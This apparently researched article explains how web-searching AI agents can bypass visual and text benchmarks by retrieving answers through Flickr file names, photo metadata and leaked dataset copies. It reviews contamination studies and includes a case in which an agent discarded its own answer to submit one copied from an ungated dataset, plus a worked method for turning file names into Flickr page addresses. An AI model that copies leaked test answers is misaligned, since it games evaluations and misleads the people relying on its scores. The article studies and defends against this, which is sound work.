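# How web search lets AI models bypass visual benchmarks: file names, metadata and source pages

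## Visual benchmarks and models that can search the web

A visual benchmark is a fixed set of images with questions and known answers that researchers use to measure what an AI model can work out from a picture. Many current models can search the web while answering a question, and many benchmark images came from the web. A model with a search tool may therefore find the page where a test image appeared and read the answer there. The problem is easiest to see in photo geolocation, the task of identifying where a photograph was taken. The right answer is a pair of coordinates, which photo-sharing sites often publish next to the picture.

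One photograph in a standard geolocation benchmark shows football supporters invading a pitch. In *SpotAgent*, Jia, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked a model where it was taken, with and without tools. Without tools, the model recognised a pitch invasion but not the teams, and gave the wrong location. With tools, it enlarged part of the picture, searched the web for the amber-and-black striped kit it saw there, and settled on a 2007 match between Wrexham and Boston United. It then gave the location of the home team's stadium.

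A model could also get the same answer more directly. The photograph comes from Flickr, a public photo-sharing site where a photo's page can show a title, tags and a position on a map. A model that reached this page could copy the location without detecting the shirts. It would get the same mark, because the marking compares only coordinates.

### What a benchmark score means

A visual benchmark is meant to measure an ability that extends beyond its particular images, and how well the score does this depends on the test conditions. For geolocation, Vo, Jacobs and Hays (2017) require in *Revisiting IM2GPS in the Deep Learning Era* that the system locate a single photo "given only the image content with no metadata". Metadata here means data about an image rather than in its pixels, such as its file name, caption, embedded tags or coordinates. If this condition holds, a high score is evidence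 that the system has learned what places look like. Jia and colleagues go further and treat a high score on one geolocation test set as a sign of robust reasoning rather than memory for famous landmarks.

Vo and colleagues also estimated how well a system could do without looking at the picture. Their baseline answers "London" to every question because London is the region with the most images, and they call this practically the best anyone can do without seeing the image. That was a fair assumption for the systems of 2017, which received pixels and returned a position, but it fails for a system that can look up the photo online.

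### Im2GPS3k and YFCC4k

Two test sets recur throughout the geolocation literature, Im2GPS3k and YFCC4k, and both come from Flickr. *IM2GPS* (Hays and Efros, 2008) gathered more than 6 million GPS-tagged images from the internet and estimated a new photo's position by comparing it with them. Its test set had 237 photos. In 2017 Vo and colleagues drew a larger test set, Im2GPS3k, from the same collection, and took YFCC4k at random from YFCC100M, a much bigger Flickr collection. They kept each photographer's pictures out of either the training data or the test data, so that a system could not benefit from having seen other shots of the same holiday.

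Im2GPS3k has 3,000 images by its original description but 2,997 in most later work. This is because only 2,997 of them have a GPS tag, as Müller-Budack, Pustu-Iren and Ewerth (2018) note, and a photo without one has no correct location to score an answer against. Using an automatic scene classifier, they counted 1,607 urban scenes, 845 natural scenes and 545 interiors. Many of the photos, such as the interiors, offer few clues to where they were taken.

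Papers disagree on the size of YFCC4k. Vo and colleagues give 4,000 images, as do Jia and colleagues and *Leveraging EfficientNet and Contrastive Learning for Accurate Global-scale Location Estimation* (2021). Pramanick, Nowara and colleagues (2022), in *Where in the World is this Image?*, count 4,536, as do Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *REVERSE*. Wei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *X Marks the Spot*, write 4K in their text and 4.5k in a table. The true count of the files in circulation is probably 4,536, which is too specific to be a rounded figure, and 4,000 is probably the nominal size. Either way, percentages from different papers may rest on slightly different sets of photos. YFCC4k is the harder of the two benchmarks for most systems, because it includes food, portraits and other everyday pictures with few geographic clues.

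The source of the answers matters most here. *YFCC100M* (Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues, 2015) describes a dataset of about 99.2 million photos and 0.8 million videos that people uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014 under Creative Commons licences. The dataset was released as a file of metadata, without the pictures. Each record contains the item's Flickr identifier, user, camera, time, title, description and tags, its location if there is one, and a direct link to its page. About 48 million of the photos have coordinates. The Im2GPS photos also came from Flickr, and had both GPS coordinates and a tag naming a country or state.

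The correct answer to a test question is therefore Flickr metadata. The researchers used the position that the uploader or camera had recorded and did not survey the places themselves. Unless the uploader has since deleted the photo or hidden its details, its public source page (the web page the benchmark image came from) may still show that position, or at least a place name in the title or tags.

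### Accuracy at a distance

No guess will match a photo's coordinates exactly, so the benchmarks count near misses. Accuracy at a distance is the share of test photos that a system places within a set distance of the true location. There are five customary distances: 1 km for street level, 25 km for city, 200 km for region, 750 km for country and 2,500 km for continent. The error is the great-circle distance, the shortest path over the surface of the globe. If the guess has latitude φ₁ and longitude λ₁, and the true location has φ₂ and λ₂, then

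d = R · arccos( sin φ₁ sin φ₂ + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ cos(λ₁ − λ₂) )

where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. Accuracy at 25 km is the number of photos with d of at most 25 km, divided by the number of photos in the test.

In an example from Müller-Budack and colleagues, a photo's true location is latitude 34.0652, longitude −5.0001, in Fez, Morocco. Their system divides the globe into cells and picks the most likely one. Its guess was off by 1,366 km with a coarse grid, 172 km with a medium grid, 5,305 km with a fine grid, and 50 km with all three combined. The 50 km and 172 km guesses both fail at street level (1 km) and city level (25 km) but count as correct at 200 km and beyond. The coarse grid's guess counts only at 2,500 km, and the fine grid's doesn't count at any threshold. If these had been guesses for four different photos, the system would have scored 0% at 1 km and 25 km, 50%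 at 200 km and 750 km, and 75% at 2,500 km.

Coordinates copied from the photo's metadata would pass at all five distance thresholds. But a model can also meet the street-level threshold by working from what the photo shows. Given a photo of the Forbidden City in Beijing, SpotAgent's base model, without SpotAgent's training, recognised Chinese palace architecture and guessed central Beijing, 1.98 km from the correct location. SpotAgent zoomed in on the ornamental beasts along the roof ridge, checked them by web search, and guessed a point 0.28 km away.

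Scores have risen since 2017, when the retrieval method of Vo and colleagues placed 7.2% of the photos in Im2GPS3k within 1 km and 19.4% within 25 km. In November 2026, Wei and colleagues reported 21.9% and 48.6% for a model that works from the image alone. REVERSE, which was trained on far fewer photos but can use web search and reverse image search, works quite differently and reached nearly the same scores, 22.5% and 48.3%.

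Even the image-only scores don't purely measure geographic reasoning. Wei and colleagues found that 86.5% of Im2GPS3k's locations lie within 1 km of a photo in MP16-Pro, a common training set also drawn from Flickr. People photograph the same sights from the same spots, so a system can score well at the 1 km threshold by matching a test picture to a photo taken nearby.

### Agents and their tools

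A tool-using model, or agent, works in a loop. It receives the image and the question, writes out its reasoning, and then either answers or writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its input. The software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation record. The model then reads the longer record and repeats the process until it gives a final answer. The logged sequence of reasoning, calls and results for one question is called a trajectory. SpotAgent may make at most six tool calls per photo.

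In one trajectory from SpotAgent's training data, the agent is given a street scene with a yellow bus. It suspects China from the paving and the bus-stop panels, then zooms in and finds the text "P1.CN". It searches for Beijing's yellow buses of the 2000s, and the results support the guess. It then searches for the coordinates of Wangfujing, a shopping district in central Beijing, and answers with a point there. None of the clues it lists indicates Wangfujing in particular. Jia and colleagues kept trajectories like this one if all the tool calls had worked and the final answer lay within 5 km of the true location, a filter that would also keep a lucky guess or a copied answer.

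Agents differ in which tools they have, and the tools differ in what they send out.

| Tool | What leaves the test environment | What the model gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | The words of a query | Titles, snippets and links of web pages |
| Reverse image search | Pixels: the whole photo or a part of it | Titles, site names and links of pages with matching or similar images |
| Geocoding | A place name or address | Coordinates |
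| Zoom | Nothing | An enlarged part of the photo |
| Code | Nothing, unless the code can reach the internet | Whatever the program reads from the file |

Text search doesn't accept images, so the model has to write a query, normally from a clue in the photo such as a shop name or the colours of a football kit. But the query can also be a string that has nothing to do with the scene. If the file name contained the photo's Flickr number, for example, the model could search for that number.

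Reverse image search needs no text query. In Li and colleagues' REVERSE, the agent draws a box around part of the photo and searches with only that part, because a search with the full photo may match something prominent that doesn't help locate the place. The agent then has to judge which of the returned pages to trust.

Geocoding contacts an outside service, Google Maps in SpotAgent's case, but it only sends a place name and receives coordinates, so the model must already have identified a possible place. In 59% of SpotAgent's runs on Im2GPS3k, geocoding was the only tool used. The model named a place from the picture and looked up its coordinates. Zooming happens locally and adds no outside information. Code, however, can open the image file and read more than the picture, including the file's name and any metadata the camera wrote into it.

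Models have a legitimate use for such tools, because a business name in a photograph is real visual evidence and few models can recall the address of every shop. On a set of street photographs full of shop signs, SpotAgent placed 19.7% within 1 km with its tools and 9.2% without them. Web search made a smaller difference on Im2GPS3k, where adding it to zoom and geocoding raised accuracy from 38.1% to 40.4% at 25 km and from 13.7% to 14.1% at 1 km.

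### Training-data contamination

A model can also answer correctly because of training-data contamination, which means that test items or their answers were in its training data, so it may recall an answer instead of working it out. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) warn in *LocationAgent* that large multimodal models may have trained on the public photos in sets such as Im2GPS3k and YFCC4k, which would inflate their results. For most commercial models this remains a suspicion, because outsiders cannot inspect the training data. Wei and colleagues report that several earlier geolocation models trained on about 48 million YFCC100M photos, and that their developers had not filtered out the Im2GPS3k test photos. How much this raised the scores is unknown. Wei and colleagues used Flickr photo numbers to filter their own model's training data, removing the YFCC4k photos and those Im2GPS3k photos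 that also appear in YFCC100M, which left 43,873,584 training images. Developers can do this because the training data is a fixed set of files that they can check before training begins. Filtering does not prevent search-time contamination, in which the model retrieves the give-away material during the test, because a model can look up a test photo that was never in its training data.

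## Contamination that happens during the search

Most measurements of search-time contamination come from text benchmarks. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term and counted how often three commercial agents found copies of a test on one website. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for leaks across more of the web and distinguished pages that only point to a benchmark from pages that contain the answer.

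### What counts as search-time contamination

Han and colleagues define search-time contamination as an agent's search returning material that contains clues to a question's answer "by virtue of being derived from the evaluation set itself". Their abstract instead describes a search that returns a source containing the test question, or a near-duplicate, alongside its answer. The two definitions agree on simple cases but differ on some harder ones.

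A copy of the dataset with questions and answers counts as contamination under either definition, as does a blog post that prints one test question with its answer as an example. A copy with the answers removed does not count, because it gives the agent no clue, though Wang and colleagues would record it as a milder kind of leak.

The article a question is based on is harder to classify. Suppose an examiner reads a published case report and writes a question about the patient's diagnosis. An agent that finds the report has probably found the answer. But the formal definition excludes the report, because it is older than the test and the test derives from it. The abstract's wording also excludes it, unless the question repeats the article closely. Wang and colleagues do count it, because one of their types of contamination explicitly includes the original article behind a question.

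Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that access to information becomes contamination when it lets a system reach its score "by a route other than the capability claimed". Finding the case report is therefore contamination in a test of diagnostic reasoning, but not in a test of literature search, where finding it is the task. They also distinguish contamination from a source document in the training data from contamination by an answer acquired during the test, since the remedies differ.

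An independent page that states the same fact, such as an encyclopedia entry or a clinical guideline, is not contamination under any of these definitions. Wang and colleagues classify it as legitimate retrieval even when it helps the agent deduce the answer. The agent may do very little reasoning, but it has used the search tool for its ordinary purpose.

A Flickr photo's source page can pair the test image with its location, as the abstract's wording requires, but the page is older than the benchmark, so it fails the formal definition for the same reason as the case report. For image benchmarks, the term therefore has to cover any retrieved material that reveals the answer, whether or not it came from the test set.

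Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in late 2025, use a similarly broad term, "solution contamination", for any case in which a model accesses information that improperly reveals a task's solution. The word "improperly" leaves open which look-ups are fair. In the centre's test logs, models solved tasks through solution contamination in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

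Under any of these definitions, search-time contamination is a property of a particular test run. Angulo and colleagues point out that a benchmark's makers cannot certify it as free of this contamination, because that depends on whether the model had web access during the run and whether it found the answers. A contamination rate therefore describes one agent using one search engine at one time.

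### Copies of the test on Hugging Face

Han and colleagues studied leaks from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, including many benchmarks with their answers. In May and June 2025 they tested Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research, three agents from the AI search company Perplexity. They chose these agents mainly because Perplexity lets testers allow or block particular sites and filter pages by date.

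The agents answered questions from three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-written questions across more than a hundred subjects. SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions. GPQA has 448 graduate-level science questions, and each agent answered them four times.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) required contributors to submit "non-searchable" questions so that models could not look up the answers. But contributors could only meet that rule for the web as it stood when they wrote their questions, and publishing the questions with their answers made them searchable. The official copies of HLE and GPQA on Hugging Face are gated, and the leaks came from ungated copies that other users had uploaded.

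To detect contamination, Han and colleagues logged the web address of every source an agent retrieved and searched the addresses for specific strings. They flagged an HLE question if any address contained both "huggingface" and "hle". For GPQA they searched for "gpqa", and for SimpleQA they searched for three spellings of the name.

| Agent | HLE | SimpleQA | GPQA (four runs per question) |
|---|---|---|---|
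| Sonar Pro | 84 of 2,500 (3.36%) | 52 of 4,326 (1.20%) | 42 of 1,792 (2.34%) |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 86 of 2,497 (3.44%) | 48 of 4,326 (1.11%) | 34 of 1,792 (1.90%) |
| Sonar Deep Research | 80 of 2,379 (3.36%) | 43 of 4,326 (0.99%) | 74 of 1,781 (4.15%) |

The totals leave out runs that failed for technical reasons. Han and colleagues summarise the result as about 3% of questions across the three benchmarks, which fits HLE but is about three times the SimpleQA rate. Pooling all nine results gives 2.1%.

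These counts are rough because the check covers only page addresses, not page contents. It can overcount, since the letters "hle" could appear in an unrelated Hugging Face address, and a page about a benchmark may not contain the question being searched. It can also undercount, since it misses copies under other names and all copies outside Hugging Face. The published code is case-sensitive, so it would also miss an address containing "SimpleQA" unless an earlier step had converted the addresses to lower case. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their detector covers only a narrow range of sources. The true rate is probably higher than the one in the table, but these data are not enough to estimate by how much.

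The logs also contain direct evidence of copying. On one HLE question, Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer, found a different one in an ungated copy of the dataset, and submitted the dataset's answer instead.

Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. The researchers suspect that several of these agents' search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. This result covers only leaks from Hugging Face, and Wang and colleagues later found a Google agent visiting answer pages on other sites.

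### Comparing groups of questions, and blocking the source

An agent that finds a copy of the test may still give the same answer, because it may already have known the answer or may ignore what it finds. Han and colleagues first estimated the effect by comparing each agent's accuracy on contaminated questions with its accuracy on the rest. On HLE, Sonar Pro scored more than 10 percentage points higher on the contaminated questions, and Sonar Deep Research scored about 20 points higher.

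The results on the other two benchmarks were weaker. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro answered every contaminated question correctly. This was about 7 points above their accuracy on the other questions, but the groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant. Sonar Deep Research gained only 1.3 points. On GPQA, the agents did no better on contaminated questions and in some cases did slightly worse.

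This kind of comparison can mislead because the two groups contain different questions. An agent may search longer when it finds a question hard, which gives it more chances to come across a copy of the test. The contaminated group would then contain a higher proportion of hard questions.

In an invented example, an agent normally answers 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones correctly. The contaminated group has 10 easy and 40 hard questions, so without any leak the agent would get 21 of the 50 right. With leaked answers it gets 10 more right, for a score of 62%. The clean group has 40 easy and 10 hard questions, and the agent gets 39 right, or 78%. Comparing the groups makes it look as if contamination lowered the agent's score by 16 points, when it actually raised it by 20. If the contaminated questions were the easier ones, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit instead.

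Blocking the source avoids most of this problem because it lets researchers compare the agent's accuracy on the same questions with and without access to the leak. Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the questions that had been contaminated in the first run. Accuracy fell by about 15 points. On GPQA, Sonar Deep Research did worse on its contaminated questions once it could no longer reach the site, an effect that the comparison of groups had hidden.

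The effect on a benchmark's overall score is much smaller. If the 15-point drop holds for Sonar Pro's 84 contaminated HLE questions, the leak added about 13 correct answers, or half a point. That could still matter when models score close together. Han and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which differ by 2.2 points on HLE.

Blocking a site is also an imperfect test. It removes any legitimate material there, which would exaggerate the effect of contamination, but leaves copies on other sites within reach, which would understate it. It is still better evidence than comparing two sets of questions that may differ in difficulty.

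Han and colleagues also ran the full benchmarks under five search conditions:

| Condition | What the agent could search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The whole web | Highest scores on HLE and SimpleQA |
| Hugging Face blocked | Everything except Hugging Face | Slightly below default on HLE and SimpleQA |
| Date cutoff | Pages from before the benchmark's release | Below default on HLE and SimpleQA, but well above no search |
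| Only Hugging Face | Hugging Face alone | Well below the date cutoff |
| No search | Nothing | Far below default on HLE and SimpleQA |

Search itself made by far the largest difference. When Sonar Deep Research could search, its score roughly tripled on HLE and more than doubled on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a little of that gain, so most of the useful material was on other sites. Some of it was surely legitimate evidence and some may have been more copies of the test, but these runs don't show how much of the gain came from each.

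The date cutoff was an attempt to do so. A page from before a benchmark's release cannot be a copy of the published benchmark, so restricting the search to older pages should remove the copies and leave most ordinary knowledge. Scores fell, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on HLE, which suggests that pages published after the release had helped. But Perplexity's filter relies on the dates recorded for each page, and pages without a recorded date may escape it. The cutoff also removes new pages unrelated to the benchmark. The fall in scores is therefore consistent with further contamination but doesn't measure it.

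GPQA scores hardly changed under any of the five conditions, probably because the agents could answer most of the questions without searching. This is consistent with the effect that blocking revealed on Sonar Deep Research's contaminated questions, because only about 4% of its GPQA runs were contaminated. Even a 15-point drop on those runs would change the overall score by 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs.

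### Three types of leak in medical benchmarks

A Hugging Face address shows that an agent came close to a benchmark, but it doesn't show whether the agent saw an answer. Wang and colleagues therefore divided search-time contamination into three types by what the agent retrieved.

*Benchmark metadata leakage* happens when a search returns the address of a page that appears to contain benchmark material, before the agent has opened the page. "Metadata" here means benchmark names and question identifiers, not the file names, captions or coordinates that accompany a photo. Wang and colleagues detect this leakage by matching addresses against a list of patterns, including dataset names, Hugging Face's dataset pages, GitHub and exam-preparation sites.

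*Question-context leakage* happens when the agent opens a page that contains the question's wording or very specific context, but not the answer. The detector finds the longest unbroken string that the page and the question share, and divides its length by the length of the question:

overlap = length of the longest shared string / length of the question

If a question has 400 characters and the page repeats 300 of them in a row, the overlap is 0.75. This measure works well for reposted questions, but it could easily miss an original article that covers the same facts in different words, even though the definition includes such articles.

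*Explicit answer leakage* happens when a page contains both the question and its correct answer. Wang and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, read each page and report a leak only if the page repeated long passages of the question word for word and paired them with the correct answer. A similar practice question with a different patient age or laboratory value did not count. When the researchers checked the results by hand, about 95% of the leaks reported on one benchmark were real. In a sample of 160 questions from another benchmark, all the reported leaks were real, but the model had missed about one in six of the real leaks.

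They applied these detectors to six sets of medical and biological questions, 6,803 in total. MedQA comes from US medical licensing exams and MedMCQA from Indian postgraduate entrance exams. They took only the medical subjects from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. MedXpertQA has specialist questions with ten answer options each. HLE-149 is a checked selection of biology and chemistry questions from HLE, and Medbullets5op consists of practice questions first posted on Twitter. The main agent was Tongyi Deep Research, whose full trajectories are open to inspection.

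The table gives the results for each benchmark. The last two columns cover all questions with an answer leak and are calculated from the counts and percentages that Wang and colleagues report for smaller groups.

| Benchmark | Questions | With metadata leakage | Accuracy without metadata leakage | Accuracy with metadata leakage | Questions with answer leakage | Accuracy with answer leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
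| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5% | 92.8% | 88.0% | 34 | 97.1% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5% | 90.2% | 86.1% | 507 | 94.9% |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 29.8% | 94.2% | 95.7% | 42 | 97.6% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6% | 37.6% | 45.0% | 23 | 73.9% |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 48.3% | 20.8% | 29.2% | 3 | 100% |
| Medbullets5op | 298 | 31.9% | 74.4% | 80.0% | 9 | 88.9% |

Answer leaks were rare on most of the benchmarks, but they affected 507 MedMCQA questions, nearly a quarter of the set. According to Wang and colleagues, older benchmarks had higher rates because websites have had years to copy and discuss the questions.

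### Metadata leakage and the 4% figure

Metadata leakage is not consistently related to accuracy. Agents scored higher on questions with this kind of leak on four benchmarks and lower on two, MedQA and MedMCQA. An agent that sees only a suspicious web address may not have learned anything about the answer.

The list of address patterns is also very broad, and includes the words "test", "question" and "quiz", as well as everything on GitHub. Many medical pages have "test" in their address because they are about diagnostic tests, so some of the pages counted as metadata leakage probably had no connection with a benchmark.

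Across the six benchmarks, the share of questions with metadata leakage also rises steadily with the average number of turns (rounds of reasoning and tool use) the agent took. On MMLU the agent averaged 6.2 turns and 30% of questions had such a leak. On MedMCQA it averaged 15.9 turns and 74% did. The more pages an agent sees, the more likely one of them is to match the list. If agents search longest on the questions they find hardest, the questions with and without metadata leakage also differ in difficulty. These numbers cast doubt on Wang and colleagues' assumption that the groups they compare are about equally difficult.

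That assumption affects their best-known result, that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%. The figure matches the difference between two scores on HLE-149, where the agent scored 24.83% on the full set and 20.78% on the questions without metadata leakage. But only three of the 149 questions had an answer leak. If the agent had got all three wrong, its score would have fallen by two points. The other two points come from questions on which the detectors found no leaked answer, and a difference in difficulty could explain them just as well.

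On MedMCQA, the benchmark with by far the most leaked answers, the same subtraction would mean, implausibly, that contamination lowered the agent's score by 2.9 points. It scored 87.34% on the full set and 90.24% on the questions without metadata leakage.

A rough alternative estimate assumes that the agent would have answered the 507 leaked MedMCQA questions at its no-search accuracy of 72.47%. It would then have got about 367 right instead of 481, which lowers the overall score by 5.4 points. This estimate is also imperfect, because it assumes that the leaked questions are of average difficulty and that legitimate search would not have helped. But it shows that 4% is not an upper limit on the possible effect. Wang and colleagues did not rerun the same questions with the leaking pages blocked, which would have given a firmer answer.

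### What happens after an answer leaks

The evidence for explicit answer leakage is stronger, because Wang and colleagues tracked the agent's prediction before and after it saw the answer. On MedQA, the agent had the correct answer in 8% of cases at the turn when the leak occurred and in 90% at the next turn. On MedMCQA, the figure rose from 19% to 79%. The starting figures are somewhat too low because turns where the agent had not yet named an answer counted as wrong, but this is unlikely to explain such large increases.

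They also used a Cox model, a statistical method from medical research, to study how long the agent took to make its first correct prediction. After an answer leak, the agent was 2.2 to 8.9 times as likely to make that prediction at any given turn, depending on the benchmark. The effect on Medbullets5op narrowly missed statistical significance. After metadata leakage, the agent was less likely to make a correct prediction on five of the six benchmarks.

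Wang and colleagues overstate their results, however, when they say that an agent reaches over 95% accuracy after an answer leak "regardless of medical task difficulty". Their own results show 72.73% accuracy on 22 MedXpertQA questions on which the answer leaked. Including one more question, on which all three types of leak occurred, raises this to 17 of 23, or 73.9%. Accuracy on Medbullets5op is also below 95%, with eight of nine correct. The 100% on HLE-149 comes from only three questions.

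A leaked answer still helped a lot on MedXpertQA, where the agent's overall accuracy was 40.6%. But the agent has to recognise the answer and use it correctly. Other websites sometimes list the options in a different order, so an agent that copies the letter "C" may choose the wrong option. Wang and colleagues saw agents make this mistake and then correct it a turn or two later.

Commercial agents can come across leaked answers far more often than Tongyi Deep Research does. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. Step Deep Research, from the Chinese company StepFun, did so for 9, and Valyu Deep Research, which draws on curated sources, did so for none. Wang and colleagues found these leaks by matching the questions against the visited pages and then checking the matches by hand.

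Web search, including any copying of leaked answers, raised Gemini's score by two points, from 97 to 99 correct answers out of 100, even though the leakage rate was 60%. A contamination rate shows how often an agent could have copied, but copying raises the score only on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong.

Valyu's clean result also depended on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues then tested Valyu on PubMedQA, whose questions come from abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research that Valyu can search. They found leaks on most of the 100 questions, but they report the figure as 78% in one place and 65 in another. Valyu's restricted set of sources had kept out copied exam questions, but it included the articles behind the PubMedQA questions.

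### Text questions and image questions

Neither study gives a contamination rate for images. Wang and colleagues worked mainly with text questions and used the text-only version of MedXpertQA. Han and colleagues must have included image questions, because their totals for Sonar Pro add up to all 2,500 HLE questions, and about 14% of those, or some 350, require the model to understand an image as well as text. They do not report separate results for the image questions.

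The count may also include image questions whose images the agent never saw. AI SDK's *Perplexity Provider*, a guide for software developers, lists image input for Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro but not for Sonar Deep Research. If the same was true in mid-2025, Sonar Deep Research had to answer the image questions from their text alone. Only 121 of its HLE runs failed, so it must have answered at least about 230 of the image questions.

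The rates from these studies therefore cannot be applied to a benchmark such as Im2GPS3k, for which they could be too high or too low. An agent can find a copy of a text question by pasting its wording into a search engine, but this does not work for a geolocation question, which has the same wording for every photo. However, every photo in Im2GPS3k came from a website that could publish its location, whereas many text questions never had a source page containing the answer. Both studies' detection methods would also probably miss an agent that copied the coordinates from a Flickr page, because the page does not have the benchmark's name in its address or repeat the question's wording.

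## How a file name or embedded data gives away the answer

To find a photo's Flickr page by text search, an agent needs an identifier, a string such as a photo number that points to one image or its source page. Some benchmarks have such a string in their file names. An agent that looks up the string and copies the photo's location has taken a metadata shortcut, which means it got the answer from data about the image instead of from what the image shows. Camera data inside the image file can allow the same shortcut without a search.

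### From a file name to a Flickr page

The project page for Müller-Budack, Pustu-Iren and Ewerth's *Geolocation Estimation of Photos using a Hierarchical Model and Scene Classification* lists the file names of three test photos. Two of the names have four parts joined by underscores, and the third has the same format after the prefix "Tokyo_00070". Flickr's developer documentation makes it possible to identify the parts as a server number, a photo number, a code called the secret and a user ID. According to Flickr's *Photo Image URLs*, the address of an image file contains the first three, and a user ID is a number with an @ sign in it. Flickr's *The Not-So-New Image Size* gives an older address format that contains the same three parts.

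An invented name in this pattern is `100200300_0a1b2c3d4e_50_11112222@N00`.

| Part of the name | What it is | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| `100200300` | Photo number | The page of this photo |
| `0a1b2c3d4e` | Secret | The image file, when combined with the photo number and server number |
| `50` | Server number | Nowhere by itself |
| `11112222@N00` | User ID | All of the photographer's public photos |

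Flickr builds the address of a photo's page from the user ID and the photo number, so this invented photo would be at `photos/11112222@N00/100200300` on Flickr's site. Photographers can choose a custom name for their pages, but the address with the user ID always works. The agent doesn't need the secret, because it only appears in the address of the image file, and the agent already has the image.

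The photo number is enough even without the user ID. Flickr gives every photo a short link, which it calculates by rewriting the photo number in base 58, with one letter or digit for each value from 0 to 57. For the invented photo,

100,200,300 = 8·58⁴ + 49·58³ + 32·58² + 3·58 + 22

so the short link ends in the five characters that stand for 8, 49, 32, 3 and 22. An agent that can run code could do this conversion in a few lines. Chan (2024), in *The surprising utility of a Flickr URL parser*, describes a program that recognises the many forms of Flickr address, including an old type of link that contains a photo number and no user ID.

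The three published file names belong to the older Im2GPS test set. Those in Im2GPS3k probably follow the same pattern, because it came from the same collection and Jia and colleagues write that its images are typically named or indexed using Flickr user IDs and associated metadata.

Such identifiers help researchers keep test photos out of training data, and they became a problem only when the models being tested could search the web.

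A file name can also lead to the answers without Flickr. Müller-Budack and colleagues' project page lists the addresses of files that give the correct coordinates of every Im2GPS and Im2GPS3k photo next to the image's name. An agent with one of these files could look up its test photo by name even if the photographer had deleted the photo from Flickr. The researchers withdrew their code and trained models in December 2025 because of concerns about misuse, but the page still lists the files' addresses. Copying from such a file would count as search-time contamination even under Han and colleagues' formal definition, because the file was made for the test.

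### Five conditions for the shortcut

A file name gives away the answer only if all of the following are true:

1. The name reaches the model, in the prompt, a file path or a web address.
2. The name leads to a page that still exists.
3. The agent's tools can reach that page.
4. The page shows the answer, or enough to work it out.
5. The model uses what it finds.

In a hypothetical test of 100 photos, the model sees every file name, and 90 of the names lead to a page that still exists. Its tools can open 45 of those pages, and 27 of them show a location. The model copies the location in 20 cases, so the shortcut works for 20% of the photos. If the model would have located 3 of those 20 correctly anyway, the shortcut raises its score by 17 percentage points.

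The model often can't search for a photo's file name because the testing software sends only the pixels, with no file name in the prompt. It could still match the picture through reverse image search. An agent that also has a code tool and a copy of the file in its working folder can find the name, because one line of code lists every file there. Sending the photo as a web address is less predictable, because the software may download the picture and pass on only the pixels, or it may leave the address in the text that the model reads.

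Other file names reach the model but can't be used to find the image online. Giudice, Paratore and colleagues (2016), in *A Classification Engine for Image Ballistics of Social Data*, uploaded photos to ten platforms and recorded what happened to the file names. WhatsApp, for example, replaced the name with the date of receipt and a short code. A Flickr name can also stop working. Müller-Budack and colleagues warn that people who download their training photos may not get all of them, because some are no longer public. But deleting a photo doesn't always remove every copy. Chan has used the Flickr address program to find photo pages that the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had saved, and Flickr photos that people had copied to Wikimedia Commons, the media library behind Wikipedia.

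A file name may be harmless when an agent can only search the web but give away the answer when the agent can also open pages. A text search returns pages that the search engine has indexed and considers relevant to the query. A photo number may appear only in the page's address, so a search for it can fail even though the page is online. An agent that can open pages can build the address from the file name and go straight to the page.

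One Flickr photo of a street in Mombasa is titled "Mombasa Kenya 2011", which identifies the city. Other titles give no clue to the place, such as "Hdr" for a photo of a beach in Chile and "phone pictures 043" for one of a Melbourne pub. If the owners of such photos have also hidden the map position and added no place tags, the pages reveal almost nothing about the location beyond what the image shows. The rest of the photographer's collection might still help, for example if the neighbouring photos are all from one holiday in Peru.

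A model may also have access to the answer but not use it, because it doesn't recognise the file name as a Flickr identifier or because it trusts its own reading of the scene. The shortcut helps most when the picture itself has few clues to its location. Astruc (2024) reports in *OpenStreetView 5M* that a visual inspection found 35% of the images in Im2GPS3k to be "non-localizable". For those photos, about 1,050 in total, metadata may be the only reliable way to get a precise answer.

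### Copied coordinates can beat correct reasoning

When the shortcut does work, it gives the model the same Flickr coordinates that the benchmark uses for marking, including any mistakes. *Where to be wary* (2016), a study of location privacy, notes that some uploaders enter the position of the main object in the photo instead of the place where they stood. If the object is a mountain several kilometres away, a model that correctly works out the photographer's position will fail the 1 km threshold, while a model that copies the coordinates will pass.

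A photo's recorded coordinates can be far from where it was taken. Flickr's documentation page *standard photos response apis for civilized age* (2008) prints a sample of the photo records that Flickr's software returns to other programs, including latitude and longitude. The photo's tags include "nyc" and "williamsburg", a neighbourhood in Brooklyn, but the longitude is missing its minus sign, which places the photo about 10,400 km away in Central Asia. If a benchmark used this record as its answer, a model that recognised Brooklyn would fail at every distance threshold.

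### The risk that SpotAgent's developers describe

In an appendix to their February 2026 paper on SpotAgent, Jia and colleagues write that a model with web search "could theoretically bypass visual reasoning" by retrieving the exact image pages or metadata from Flickr. As a precaution, they replaced the original names with randomized hashes.

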